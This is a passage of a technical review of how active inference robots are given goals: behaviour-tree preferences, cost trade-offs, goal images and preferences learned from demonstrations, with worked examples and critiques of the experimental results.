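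Suppose the robot's belief gives an 8% chance that it is already at the table. In the published model, driving gets it there 90% of the time, and if it had already arrived, driving leaves it there 95% of the time. Driving therefore gives a probability of

0.95 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.90

whereas staying idle leaves the probability at 0.08. The expected free energy is about 1.2 for driving and 14.4 for idling, so the robot drives.

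The robot looks only one action ahead, because comparing long plans would take too much computation. The behaviour tree supplies the long-range plan as a series of subgoals, which the designer chooses by hand or with a planning program. The robot can get from each subgoal to the next with a single action if everything goes as expected, and it works out extra actions when something goes wrong.

### A box in the way

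In the main test, a simulated robot with wheels and one arm had to take an object from a crate and put it on a table. There was a 50% chance that a box already occupied the spot, and the robot couldn't see the table until it got there. Pezzato, Corbato and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of the article, list the five actions the robot could use:

| Action | What must be true first | What it makes true |
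| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive to a place | Nothing | The robot is there and the object is within reach |
| Pick up the object | The object is within reach and the gripper is empty | The robot is holding the object |
| Place the object | The spot is free | The object is on the spot |
| Push the box | The gripper is empty | The spot is free |
| Put the object on the robot's own tray | Nothing | The gripper is empty |

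The tree first sets the preference for holding the object to [1, 0]. Picking it up would achieve this, so the robot selects that action, but the object is out of reach. The robot then adds a preference of [2, 0] for the object being within reach, temporarily removes "pick up" from the available actions and chooses again. It selects driving, which has no preconditions. Once the object is within reach, the robot deletes the extra preference and picks the object up.

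At the table, the tree adds a preference for the object being on its spot. The robot selects "place", detects the box and adds a preference of [2, 0] for the spot being free. To free the spot it has to push the box, which requires an empty gripper, so the preference for holding the object becomes [1, 2]. The tree's preference for holding remains, but the missing precondition outweighs it. The robot then takes a detour that nobody wrote into the tree. It puts the object on its tray and pushes the box aside, then deletes the extra preferences, picks the object up again and places it on the table.

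Every missing precondition gets the value 2, and every preference from the tree gets 1. A precondition therefore overrides the tree when the two conflict, but two conflicting preconditions would have equal rank. This also means the robot will temporarily give up any of the tree's preferences if doing so helps it complete a later step, so Pezzato and colleagues put safety rules in the tree itself. In their example, a sequence starts with a battery check, which the robot has to pass before the tick can reach the rest of the task.

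### What the numbers mean

Under the 2023 article's definition, the pair [1, 0] is a probability distribution. Because the logarithm of 0 is undefined, the calculation adds a tiny number, such as e^−16, which gives the outcome of not being at the table a probability of about 1 in 9 million. This makes the preference extremely strong, and its strength comes from a constant that prevents numerical errors, not from a decision about the task.

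The 2020 version defines the same numbers as logarithms of preferences, so [1, 0] gives probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, which is a soft preference. The robot drives to the table under both definitions, but a designer couldn't tell from the tree how strong the preference is.

The pair [1, 2] doesn't add up to 1. Under the 2023 definition, it rescales to 1/3 for holding the object and 2/3 for an empty gripper. As with the arm that tossed its cup, this preference would favour a way of emptying the gripper that works two times in three over a reliable one. The problem didn't arise in the experiments because only one action empties the gripper, but it could if a designer added a second.

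### Six nodes instead of 27

Pezzato and colleagues also ran the system on a real TIAGo robot, which stocked a product on a shelf in a mock-up shop. They reused the tree from the simulation and changed only the object and the locations. They don't report the number of trials or the success rate, so the experiments show that the method can work but not how often it does.

They do compare the sizes of the trees. An ordinary tree with the same reactions would need 27 nodes, while theirs has 6. They call this a reduction of about 88%, although these counts give 78%. The count also leaves out much of what the designer has to write:

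- the five states that the robot keeps track of, which are its location and whether the object is within reach, in the gripper or in place and the spot is free
- the preconditions and effects of the five actions, and how likely each action is to work
- the rules that turn sensor readings into statements such as "the object is within reach"

According to Pezzato and colleagues, a designer writes the action models once, when defining the robot's skills, and can then reuse them for other tasks. This avoids some of the repeated reward tuning that Wen objects to. To stock a different product, the user only has to change the product name and location.

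But prior preferences aren't the main reason the tree is so small. An earlier method by Colledanchise and colleagues, which doesn't use active inference, needs only one node, the final goal, and works backwards from it through the preconditions and effects of the actions. *CABTO* (2026), another paper on behaviour trees for robots, also describes an action by its preconditions and by what it makes true or false. Pezzato and colleagues prefer their method because the designer can limit improvisation to certain parts of the task. They accept that a conventional planner could react about as well if it filtered out sensor noise and replanned as often.

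They also argue that their robot copes better with false sensor readings, because it keeps a belief about each state. If a robot is 99% sure that it is holding an object and its sensor is right nine times in ten, one false reading lowers the belief to about 92% and the robot carries on, whereas an ordinary behaviour tree would switch to another branch at once. In the experiments, however, the robot's model treated its sensors as always right, so under the published formula a single false reading would overturn the belief.

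### A cost function below the preference

A prior node doesn't specify how the robot should move. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Modal MPPI and Active Inference for Reactive Task and Motion Planning* (Zhang, Pezzato and colleagues, 2024), links each action to a cost function. A motion planner simulates many possible movements and gives more weight to those with lower costs. The cost of pushing a block has four terms: the robot's distance from the block, the block's distance from the goal, the block's orientation, and whether the robot is behind the block. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on tuning the weights of these terms.

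The planner adds up these costs over time, so they amount to a reward function with the sign reversed. The designer specifies the desired state as a preference, but still has to design a reward to get the robot there.

The earlier system tried alternative actions in an order fixed by the designer. The follow-up's planner evaluates pushing and pulling at the same time and can blend them. In 120 simulations, a robot had to move a block into a corner. With pulling alone, it couldn't fit the block tightly into the corner, and with pushing alone, it couldn't get a block out of another corner. With both actions available, it completed the task in every arrangement tested.

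Zhang and colleagues then compared an active inference system controlling a simulated arm with a ready-made reinforcement learning agent at stacking cubes, with 50 trials per case. The learned agent placed the cube slightly more accurately when nothing disturbed it, while the active inference system did better when the cubes moved unexpectedly. The comparison isn't quite even, because the learned agent's task didn't include releasing the cube. A real arm also recovered when someone moved the cube or took it away.

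### Choosing between time and radiation

Sometimes a user cares more about the costs of a robot's plan than about which state the robot reaches. *Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference* (Amorese et al., 2024) lets the user express a preference over those costs. The task itself is a separate formula in temporal logic, a notation for requirements about what must happen and in what order. For example, a formula might require a Mars rover to collect a sample before returning and never to enter a crater. The robot considers only plans that satisfy the formula.

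The robot keeps only the Pareto-optimal plans among these, meaning those for which no other plan is better on one cost without being worse on another. The user can't know beforehand which combinations of costs are possible, so they describe what they would like with a normal distribution. Its mean is the combination they want, and its covariance determines its width in each direction. Active inference then uses this distribution to choose among the remaining plans.

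Suppose the user wants the rover to take about 90 minutes and absorb about 6 micrograys of radiation, with standard deviations of 10 minutes and 1 microgray. Ignoring a constant, the preference part of a plan's score is

½[((time − 90)/10)² + ((radiation − 6)/1)²]

and lower is better. With invented costs for three routes, the scores are:

| Route | Time | Radiation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
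| Fast | 80 min | 8 µGy | 2.5 |
| Middle | 100 min | 6.5 µGy | 0.6 |
| Sheltered | 120 min | 4 µGy | 6.5 |

The rover takes the middle route. It would never do so under a reward function that subtracts a fixed number of points for each minute and each microgray, because any radiation penalty large enough to make the middle route score better than the fast one makes the sheltered route score better still. A designer could make the reward favour the middle route by keeping running totals of time and radiation in the robot's state and rewarding the final combination, but few people would write a reward that way, so in this case a compromise is easier to specify as a preference.

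The normal distribution also penalises results that are better than the user asked for. A new route with 70 minutes and 4 micrograys would score 4.0, worse than the middle route. Amorese and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only Pareto-optimal plans. The new route is faster than the middle one and has a lower radiation dose, so the rover discards the middle route before applying the preference.

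The robot has to learn the costs from experience, so expected free energy also counts expected information gain in a route's favour. Suppose the robot's estimate for the fast route could easily be off by 10 minutes, and one trip would narrow the error to about 2. The uncertainty raises the route's preference score to 3.0, and the expected information gain subtracts 1.6, for a total of 1.4. The rover still takes the middle route, which it knows well. If the user doubles both standard deviations, the fast route scores −0.9 and the middle route 0.2, so the rover tries the fast one. Amorese and colleagues recommend widening the distribution when users are unsure of the mean or want to learn about other trade-offs.

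Tests of the method used 750 random grid worlds and a dishwashing task for a robot arm, trained on 500 simulated instances. In the dishwashing task, the user can ask for faster, riskier work when the restaurant is busy and slower, safer work when it is quiet. The method outperformed the alternatives. It learned several of the best trade-offs while following the user's preference, and the user could adjust the balance between learning a range of trade-offs and following the preference. But the tests started from a given preference, so they don't show whether people can write a mean and a covariance that express what they want.

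### Mistakes the user might not notice

The tree's preferences are conditions for the robot to make true, so a user can leave one out. If the tree specifies only that a bottle should be on the shelf, the robot returns success even when the bottle is lying on its side. It can be equally hard to notice when a condition is defined wrongly. Zhang and colleagues' arm counts as holding its 6 cm cube whenever the gap between its fingers is close to 6 cm, even if something else is between them.

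Mistakes in the list of actions are more likely to be noticed. The 2020 list doesn't require the robot to hold an object before placing it, because the tree already includes a preference for holding. If a designer removed that preference, the robot could perform the placing action with an empty gripper. The sensors would still show that the object wasn't on the table, so the node would keep returning "running", and somebody would notice that the robot was stuck.

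A goal that none of the actions can achieve is more dangerous. Idling may then be the robot's best choice, and in the published pseudocode, choosing to idle at the first attempt counts as success. Pezzato and colleagues prove that their method reaches its goals, but the proof assumes that at least one action can achieve each goal and that the list of preconditions and effects is correct, both of which a designer would have to check.

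A badly chosen preference in the trade-off system can lead to the wrong compromise, but it can't make the rover skip part of its task, because every candidate plan satisfies the formula. Suppose the user asks for 60 minutes and 2 micrograys, which none of the three routes offers. The rover doesn't report this as a problem. It takes the middle route with the original standard deviations, but if the standard deviation for radiation is 2 micrograys instead of 1, it takes the fast route, which has the most radiation. When a request is impossible, the standard deviations act as weights, even if the user meant them only to express uncertainty.

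The user can at least compare the result with the request, since both are in minutes and micrograys. That is easier than working out what a set of reward weights implies. But the comparison wouldn't reveal an effect the user forgot to list, such as wear on the wheels.

### Preferences in the user's own words

Few people who work in a shop or a restaurant would want to write a covariance matrix or a behaviour tree, but language models can now write the trees. In *LLM-HBT* (2025), a language model turns a person's instructions into a behaviour tree for a group of robots, using ready-made templates for the nodes. When a node fails, the system reassigns the work and adds new branches. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025), the language model interprets the user's intent while the robot works, and this interpretation activates parts of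 the tree.

*From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) runs generated behaviour trees on a real robot. A vision-language model compares images taken before and after an action to determine whether a condition holds, such as whether a strawberry is in the blender. Designers don't have to write a rule like the one about the 6 cm gap, but they have to trust that the model's reading of the images is accurate.

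These trees select actions that the robot has already learned or that programmers have written. A language model could just as easily write prior nodes, since each one only has to name a desired state, but no published robot experiment seems to have tested this. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, goes further and proposes expressing an agent's beliefs, preferences and safety constraints in natural language, so that people can read and supervise them. *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (2026) still uses a numerical vector, with a value for each object, to set a robot arm's preference over how its whole length covers the objects.

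Outside active inference, robots already follow preferences that people state in words. In *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control*, Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues use a language model to adapt how a robot drives, for instance so that it doesn't speed through a hospital. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators name the qualities they care about in their own words, and the system learns a single reward model that takes these descriptions as input.

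*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) teaches a robot both to carry out a stated preference and to recognise which preference a demonstration shows. The robot can then label demonstrations of a new task itself, which it did with 96.4% accuracy. This raised how often a real robot followed the stated preference from 52.5% to 92.5%, while its task success rate stayed about the same. The success rate alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether a robot did the task the way the user wanted.

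Users also leave some preferences unstated. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) tested whether models could infer a preference from a few unlabelled demonstrations and apply it to a vague instruction. In planning tasks with clear categories, the strongest models made almost no errors when told the preference, but did much worse when they had to infer it. Without demonstrations, their accuracy fell by more than a third.

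A robot could instead ask the user what they prefer. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) applies expected free energy to language-model agents that look for missing information, and it cites earlier work that uses language models to help choose informative questions about people's preferences. The shop robot and the rover would never ask such a question, because their information terms cover uncertainty about the world and both systems take the preference as given. To make asking worthwhile, a designer would have to include the user's wishes among the things the robot is uncertain about.

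## A goal image on a real robot arm

A user who can't express a goal in numbers can sometimes photograph it and use the photograph as a prior preference over observations. Fujii and Murata (2025) tried this on a real robot arm in *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*.

The arm faced a dish, a pan, and a pot with a separate lid. The scene also included a red ball, a blue ball or both. A camera opposite the arm recorded the scene. The operator supplied an image of the desired result, such as the red ball in the pan, and the arm had 50 time steps, or about ten seconds, to achieve it.

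The robot learned its generative model from demonstrations. People steered the arm through eight kinds of behaviour, such as moving a ball from the dish to the pan, and recorded five examples of each valid pair. One network, the world model, learned to compress camera images into hidden states, predict how those states change, and turn them back into images. Another network sorted the recorded movements into 64 "abstract actions", each 50 steps long. A third learned to predict the state after an abstract action directly from the current state, which let the robot evaluate all 64 actions in 2.4 milliseconds instead of 72. The robot then carried out the action with the lowest expected free energy.

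### From a photograph to a score

The images are small, at 64 by 80 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 15,360 numbers. Fujii and Murata put a bell curve (a Gaussian) around each number in the goal image, all with the same variance σ². If gᵢ is a number in the goal image and oᵢ is the same number in a predicted image, the log preference is

ln p(o | C) = −γ Σ (oᵢ − gᵢ)² + constant, where γ = 1/(2σ²)

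The constant doesn't affect the choice, which leaves the squared difference between the two images, added up over all the pixels and multiplied by γ, the preference precision. The score of an action is therefore

G = γ × expected squared error − expected information gain

For example, suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a ball covers 20 pixels and differs from its background by 0.5 in each of the three colour channels. If an action leaves the ball on the dish instead of moving it to the pan, the image differs from the goal image in both places, and the squared error is 2 × 20 × 3 × 0.25 = 30.

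Writing this preference takes one photograph and one number. As with other log preferences, a reward maximiser could use it as a reward function.

### Moving balls and lids

Fujii and Murata ran 140 trials with balls and 24 with the lid. They compared their system with a diffusion policy, a neural network that learns to imitate demonstrations by turning random noise into a movement step by step. They also tested their own system without the third network, so that it had to simulate each movement in full. These are the success rates:

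| Task | Active inference | Diffusion policy | Active inference without the third network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move the red ball | 61.4% | 18.6% | 40.0% |
| Move the blue ball | 74.3% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| Open the lid | 75.0% | 25.0% | 83.3% |
| Close the lid | 100% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| All trials | 70.7% | 24.4% | 37.2% |

The large difference between 70.7% and 24.4% doesn't show that preferences make goals easier to specify, because the diffusion policy also received a goal image and mostly failed at grasping and placing the balls. The last column is more informative about the goal, because the robot had the same photograph and the same kind of preference there, but its success rate fell by almost half due to worse predictions.

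### Looking under the lid

In another test, the blue ball was in the pan and the lid was on the pot, so the robot couldn't tell whether the red ball was inside. Fujii and Murata calculated the expected free energy of moving the blue ball to the dish, which was the goal, and of opening the lid.

The robot chose the action with the lower score. With a precision of 100, moving the ball scored 42,100 and opening the lid scored 145,000, so the robot moved the ball. With a precision of 0.0001, the scores were −4.67 and −6.11, so it opened the lid.

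These four scores imply an expected squared error of about 421 and an information gain of 4.7 for moving the ball, and about 1,450 and 6.3 for opening the lid. The robot therefore opens the lid at any precision below about 0.0015. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a precision of 100 means a standard deviation of 0.07 for each colour value. A precision of 0.0001 means a standard deviation of 71, so the preference hardly distinguishes black from white. The robot looked into the pot because the experimenters had set the precision so low that the goal had almost no effect on its choice.

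Fujii and Murata acknowledge that the switch to exploring depends on a setting they tuned by hand, and that they didn't evaluate whether exploring helps the robot complete a task. Exploring couldn't have helped much in this task, since the goal concerned only the blue ball, which was in plain view.

The same laboratory has better evidence that exploring can help. In *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model*, Yokozawa, Fujii and colleagues (2025) gave goal images to a wheeled robot in a furnished room. The robot reached the place in the image in 75% of 36 trials, compared with 53% without the information term. The whole benefit came from trials that began in front of lookalike chairs, where the robot couldn't tell where it was. It succeeded in 78% of those trials with the term and 28% without it. In the other trials it did slightly worse with the term,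 at 72% compared with 78%.

Yokozawa and colleagues got these results by raising the precision during each trial. In a full trial of about 31 decisions, it starts near 0.08, passes the halfway point at the tenth decision and levels off near 3. The schedule depends on the number of decisions made, not on the robot's uncertainty, so a robot that recognises the room at once still begins with a weak goal, and one that is lost after fifteen decisions heads for the goal anyway. Yokozawa and colleagues call the schedule a heuristic and say that setting the balance automatically remains an open problem.

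### A ball that was never there

Most of the arm's failures came from the world model. In one case, only a blue ball was present, but the model predicted that moving a ball from the pot to the pan would result in an image with red balls on both the dish and the pan. Nobody had demonstrated this action with an empty pot, so the model had never learned that nothing would happen.

This kind of error can make a useless action look like the best one. In some trials the arm closed its gripper without grasping the ball, moved to the right place and opened the gripper, because the model had predicted that the ball would end up there. Each abstract action lasted the whole trial, so the system could not detect the mistake and select another action.

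The goal image in these trials was correct, and a reward maximiser planning with the same model could have made the same mistake. But specifying a goal by its result makes a robot rely more on its model's predictions. The household robot's designers specified each pose for grasping an object, whereas this arm had to predict which movement would put the ball in the pan.

### When the goal changes only a few pixels

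Fujii and Murata also tested their system on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm operates a sliding door, a drawer and two lights. Again both systems received goal images:

| Task | Active inference | Diffusion policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the slider | 43.8% | 1.6% |
| Open or close the drawer | 93.8% | 68.3% |
| Switch the light bulb | 0% | 52.6% |
| Switch the LED | 11.8% | 16.7% |
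| Overall | 37.5% | 34.8% |

The overall figures are close, but the results for individual tasks differ greatly. The active inference system did well with the slider and the drawer, which are large. It never managed to switch the light bulb, although the diffusion policy succeeded in about half its attempts.

A likely reason is that a light changes very few pixels. Suppose it covers 6 pixels and turning it on changes each colour value by 0.8. Leaving it off then adds 6 × 3 × 0.64 = 11.5 to the squared error. If the arm stops in a slightly different position from the photograph, and 100 pixels differ by 0.3 in each colour, that adds 27. The error is therefore lower if the robot matches the arm's position and leaves the light off than if it turns the light on and stops in the wrong position.

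This is an inference, because Fujii and Murata didn't test why their system failed with the light bulb. The world model may have failed to learn what the switch does. The diffusion policy also replanned every 16 steps, while the active inference system's movements lasted 50 steps, which could matter for a small switch.

However, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested the general suspicion on other systems in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*. They studied planners that choose actions by the distance between a predicted image and a goal image. In nine simulated tasks, they positioned the robot's hand and the object it was handling independently. They then compared how much the distance changed when the hand was moved 5 cm and when the object was left just far enough off target to fail the task. When they measured distance in raw pixels, moving the hand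 had 6 to 35 times as large an effect as misplacing the object.

So pixel error can give little weight to what the user cares about, though it doesn't always. The balls on Fujii and Murata's table were also small, and the arm usually moved them correctly. Perhaps the demonstrated movements ended with the arm in similar positions, making the ball the main difference between the predicted images.

### Learned similarity instead of pixels

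One remedy is to compare images by what they have in common rather than by their pixels. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2021), in *Contrastive Active Inference*, point out that pixel similarity is also a poor measure of how close the robot is to its goal. If the goal is behind a closed door, the robot's view looks nothing like the goal image, even though the robot only has to open the door.

They trained a network to give a number f(o, s) for how well an image o fits a state s. In training, the network sees each state with its own image and with images from other moments, and learns to give the true match a higher number. To judge a predicted state against a goal image g, the robot calculates

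f(g, s) − ln[(1/K) Σ exp f(oⱼ, s)]

where the oⱼ are K other images from its experience. Suppose a predicted state gets 4 for the goal image and 1, 0 and −1 for three others. Its value is 4 − 0.31 = 3.69. A vague state that gets 4 for all the images has a value of 0, so the robot can't satisfy the goal with a state that fits everything.

Mazzaglia and colleagues compared this method with pixel matching on a simulated arm that has to touch a sphere with its tip. Pixel matching failed in every run. Almost all of the image was fixed background, so a completely wrong pose got a value of 0.98, compared with 1.00 for the right one. The contrastive agent learned the task faster than reinforcement learning agents that received the benchmark's own reward.

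That is a good result for goal images, because a single picture replaced a reward function. But the experimenters had to keep the sphere in one place so that the picture stayed correct. Each time the sphere moved, a user would need a new goal image, though the same reward function would still apply.

The learned comparison can also be wrong. In a grid world where the goal was one particular corner, the network gave high values to all four corners, though it gave the highest to the correct one. Mazzaglia and colleagues warn that an agent that has never seen the desired result may settle for the most similar state it knows. For example, a robot asked to put a cup on an unfamiliar shelf might use a familiar one. A designer can calculate how much each mistake counts with pixel error, but can't work that out by inspecting a trained network.

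Fujii, Isomura and Murata used the contrastive method on a real robot in 2024. The robot successfully reached for an object 96% of the time, compared with 71% for an earlier method, according to a project report from the Japanese research agency JST. Reaching is an easier test than moving an object because the arm's own position is the goal.

When the goal is to move an object, learned features don't reliably remove the bias towards the arm. Sakib and colleagues repeated their measurement with several widely used image networks. With most of them, a hand 5 cm out of place still counted about 2 to 14 times as much as a failed task. A simple readout could locate the object from the same features, but the object's position had too little weight in the distance.

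They then had a planner that used such features try six tasks with objects, 12 times each. They gave it a perfect copy of the simulator to rule out wrong predictions. It failed all 72 times. Since its predictions and the goal image were both correct, the most likely cause is the measure of closeness.

The same planner succeeded in 65 of the 72 attempts when Sakib and colleagues replaced the final image with one from 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration. As the planner matched the recorded arm position, the arm moved the object as it had in the recording. This works like goal shaping, except that a recording supplies the intermediate targets instead of the designer. This success rate is an upper limit because the demonstration came from the same episode the robot was trying to complete.

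A practical version searches the robot's training recordings for a route to the goal and takes nearby images from that route. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, this raised the success rate for distant goals from 5% to 71%. The user still supplies only the final image, but the recordings have to cover a route to it.

### What else is in the photograph

A goal image also specifies things the user never thought about, such as the lighting and the position of every object in the background. The harm this does depends on whether the robot can affect them.

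Suppose the goal photo shows the cup on the shelf and a cereal box on the table, but somebody has since moved the box to the counter. The box covers 200 pixels and differs from its background by 0.5 in each colour, so the mismatches at the table and the counter add up to a squared error of 300. If the arm can't reach the box, every plan's error includes this 300, and the ranking of plans doesn't change. If the arm can reach it, putting the box back reduces the error by 300, while putting a 20-pixel cup on the shelf reduces it by only 30, so a robot with time for just one of these would move the box.

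The effect of lighting is less obvious. If the room is 0.05 brighter everywhere than in the photograph, the squared error rises by about 38, and most of that increase is the same for every plan. But a dark arm left in front of a pale table partly cancels the extra brightness. If the arm covers 300 pixels and is 0.3 darker than the table, the penalty for leaving it there falls from 81 to 54. This weakens the preference for moving the arm out of the way, even though the user didn't intend the room's brightness to be part of the goal.

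Learned similarity can help with this. Mazzaglia and colleagues repeated the sphere task with videos playing in the background and small changes to the colours and camera angle. The goal image kept its plain background, and their agent still learned the task. A reinforcement learning agent with a contrastive model also learned it, but one that had to reconstruct every image failed. The tolerance for backgrounds therefore came from how the agents learned to represent images, and a reward-based agent could have it too.

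Goal images have been harder to use in real rooms. Yokozawa and colleagues' wheeled robot also avoided comparing pixels, using a network that had learned to judge how far apart two views were in the room. But when the researchers added stools, and in some trials changed the colour of the stools visible from the start or in the goal image, success fell from 75% to 37.5% over 16 trials. Some of these trials changed only the obstacles, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of a misleading goal image. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) describes how unfamiliar objects in view can also lead world models to predict things that aren't there, which makes the robot choose a worse plan.

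A photograph can also specify too little. *Rearrangement* (2020), a proposal for testing household robots, points out that a goal image doesn't specify where objects outside the picture should go, and may be unable to show that one object belongs inside another. On Fujii and Murata's table, a picture of the pot with its lid on looks the same whether or not there is a ball inside. A user who wants the ball in the covered pot can't ask for it with that picture alone, because a robot could match the picture without touching the ball.

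Someone also has to produce the photograph, which can mean doing the task by hand first if the result doesn't exist yet. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) lets users draw the result instead, and a line drawing can leave out the lighting and any object that doesn't matter. The robots learned by imitation from 80,000 recorded attempts, each paired with a computer-generated sketch or another version of the final image. With distracting objects on the counter, people rated the sketch-guided robot about 1.6 times as highly as an image-guided one for putting things in the right place.

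Another way to get a goal image is to have an image editor change a picture of the current scene to show the result, which keeps the current lighting and clutter. But the editor may alter the background or invent objects, and the robot would treat these errors as part of the goal. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) therefore judges edited images by whether a robot succeeds with them, not by how good they look. Its editor first predicts where the objects are and where they should end up, then draws the picture to match.

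The user can also give a target pose instead of a picture. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) trains a network to convert a pose into the representation that a robot's world model uses for a complete observation of the goal. In simulation, planning towards the pose worked as well as planning towards the complete observation, and sensor noise didn't affect the goal. When the goal was only to move a cube, the user didn't have to specify the arm's position, because the network could fill it in from the current state. This removes most of a goal image's accidental content, but the user has to know the cube's target coordinates, which a photograph doesn't require.

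## Preferences learned from demonstrations and successes

A photograph or target pose specifies how a task should end, but not how to get there. In *R-AIF*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that a preference for a single goal state is too sparse, because it gives a robot far from the goal little indication of which states lead towards it. They also consider it impractical for a designer to write a fuller distribution by hand in realistic tasks, where the robot has to infer the state of the world from camera images.

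The R-AIF system (for "robust active inference") learns what to prefer at each moment from a few demonstrations and from its own attempts, which a success test sorts into successes and failures.

### Scoring each step of an attempt

R-AIF has two main models. The world model predicts how each action changes the state. Given a camera image but no actions, the preference model predicts the sequence of states that a successful attempt would go through next.

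To train the preference model, the program goes back over each finished attempt and gives every step a score ρ between −1 and 1:

1. A step at which the robot has achieved the goal gets 1.
2. Going backwards from there, the score shrinks by a fixed factor at each step and drops to 0 once it is small enough.
3. Every step of a successful demonstration gets 1, apart from the first.
4. If the robot never achieved the goal, the last step gets −1, and the score shrinks towards 0 going backwards.

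For example, if the factor is 0.9 and the arm gets the cup onto the shelf at step 50, step 49 scores 0.9, step 40 scores 0.35 and step 20 scores 0.04. If the arm had failed, step 40 would have scored −0.35.

Both models turn a camera image into a list of numbers that stands for the state. Training adjusts the preference model's list ŝ to minimise

−ρ × sim(ŝ, s)

where s is the world model's list for the same image. The similarity sim is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A positive score therefore pulls the preferred state towards what the robot saw, and a negative score pushes it away. On steps with positive scores, the preference model also learns to predict the next state, so it learns to continue successful attempts and not failed ones. (The published pseudocode limits the final scores to between 0 and 1, which would erase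 the negative ones. The text relies on negative scores, so this is probably a misprint.)

The robot then imagines its own future with the world model and a preferred future with the preference model. A policy network learns to choose actions that maximise, over the imagined steps,

r + sim(s, ŝ) − IG

Here r is the predicted reward and IG is the expected information gain about the world model. Nguyen and colleagues treat r + sim as an approximation of the log preference, so an outcome with one more point of reward counts as about 2.7 times as probable.

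The minus sign before IG is unusual, because expected free energy normally counts information gain in a policy's favour. R-AIF penalises information gain so that the robot chooses actions whose results it can predict. Two bonuses, each weighted 0.0003, still encourage exploration by favouring varied actions and uncertain future states.

### Sixteen simulated tasks

Nguyen and colleagues tested R-AIF on the mountain car, this time with camera images, and on 15 tasks for simulated robot arms. They provided about 22 demonstration episodes for the mountain car, 6 for each of the 13 tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, and 40 for each of the two from the robosuite benchmark. The demonstrations came from reinforcement learning agents that could observe the full state.

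The main comparison is with DreamerV3, a leading reinforcement learning method that also learns a world model. Each system ran four times per task, and these are some of the success rates over the last 100 training episodes:

| Task | R-AIF | DreamerV3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain car | 100% | 90% |
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Push an object | 60% | 10% |
| Pick and place | 10% | 0% |
| Open a door (robosuite) | 100% | 0% |
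| Lift a block (robosuite) | 40% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 tasks | 79% | 59% |

Two earlier active inference agents averaged less than 25%. R-AIF did well even at pushing, where the demonstrating agent itself struggled.

However, the paper mentions demonstrations only for R-AIF. DreamerV3 apparently had to find its first successes by chance, which is very hard when the reward is the same everywhere except at the goal. The study also had no ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see how much it contributes. We therefore can't tell whether R-AIF did better because of its learned preference or because it had demonstrations.

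### Five demonstrations and a regret

In *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026) gave every system the same five demonstration episodes per task. Their own system is MYOE ("master your own expertise"), a successor to R-AIF.

MYOE is meant to fix a weakness of behaviour cloning, which trains a robot to copy the demonstrator's actions. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger mistakes. A robot that has learned which states to prefer can, in principle, work out how to get back to them.

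The method works as follows:

1. The preference model predicts the next preferred state from the current situation and the goal. The goal can be an instruction, an image or a set of numbers that the network learns.
2. It learns only from successful episodes, whether a demonstrator or the robot produced them. Unlike in R-AIF, failures don't push the preferred state away.
3. Because several routes can lead to the same goal, the model makes several predictions and blends them, with weights that depend on the goal.
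4. A reward model estimates the reward r₁ for the state the robot expects to reach and the reward r₂ for the preferred state.
5. The policy network receives the preferred state as an input and learns to maximise

R = r₁ − (r₂ − r₁) + αH

The part in brackets is the preference regret. H is the entropy of the predicted state, which encourages exploration, and its weight α is about 0.0003.

Suppose the reward is 1 when the cup is on the shelf and 0 otherwise, and the preferred future has the cup on the shelf by the tenth step. If we ignore the entropy, the robot gets 1 − (1 − 1) = 1 for the tenth step if its own plan also has the cup on the shelf then, and 0 − (1 − 0) = −1 if it doesn't.

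Nguyen and colleagues argue that this protects the robot from poor demonstrations. If the robot finds a better way, r₁ is higher than r₂ and the regret becomes a bonus. That is correct, but it also means that the reward overrides the preference when the two disagree.

In fact, the formula rearranges to

R = 2r₁ − r₂ + αH

so it counts the robot's own reward twice, and the preferred state matters only through the reward predicted for it. If two states have the same predicted reward, they have the same regret, even if one is on the demonstrated path and the other is far from it. One of the equations also suggests that the preferred future depends only on where the robot starts. In that case r₂ is the same whatever the robot does next, and subtracting it can't change which actions are best. The learned preference could still help as an input to the policy network, which might learn to head for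 the preferred state. But the notation isn't consistent enough to be sure how the program calculates r₂.

Training also penalizes the policy network, with a weight of 0.5, when its actions differ from the demonstrator's, so MYOE still copies actions to some extent.

### Better results with equal demonstrations

The simulated tests covered 32 tasks: 26 from Meta-World, two from robosuite and four in a kitchen. To provoke the errors that trouble behaviour cloning, the experimenters added noise to the robot's actions in the kitchen and changed the goal in each episode elsewhere. The average success rates were:

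| Method | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| MYOE | 88% |
| DreamerV3 with imitation of the demonstrator | 52% |
| Behaviour cloning that also learns from its own successes (three versions) | 34–44% |
| PPO with adversarial imitation | 10% |
| PPO with imitation of the demonstrator | 7% |

PPO is a common reinforcement learning method that doesn't use a world model. MYOE succeeded at least 97% of the time on 23 of the 32 tasks, but only 36% of the time at reaching a point, 30% at a soccer task and 8% at inserting a peg from the side. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the soccer result to small objects that cover few pixels. Fujii and Murata's arm likely has the same problem with its light bulb.

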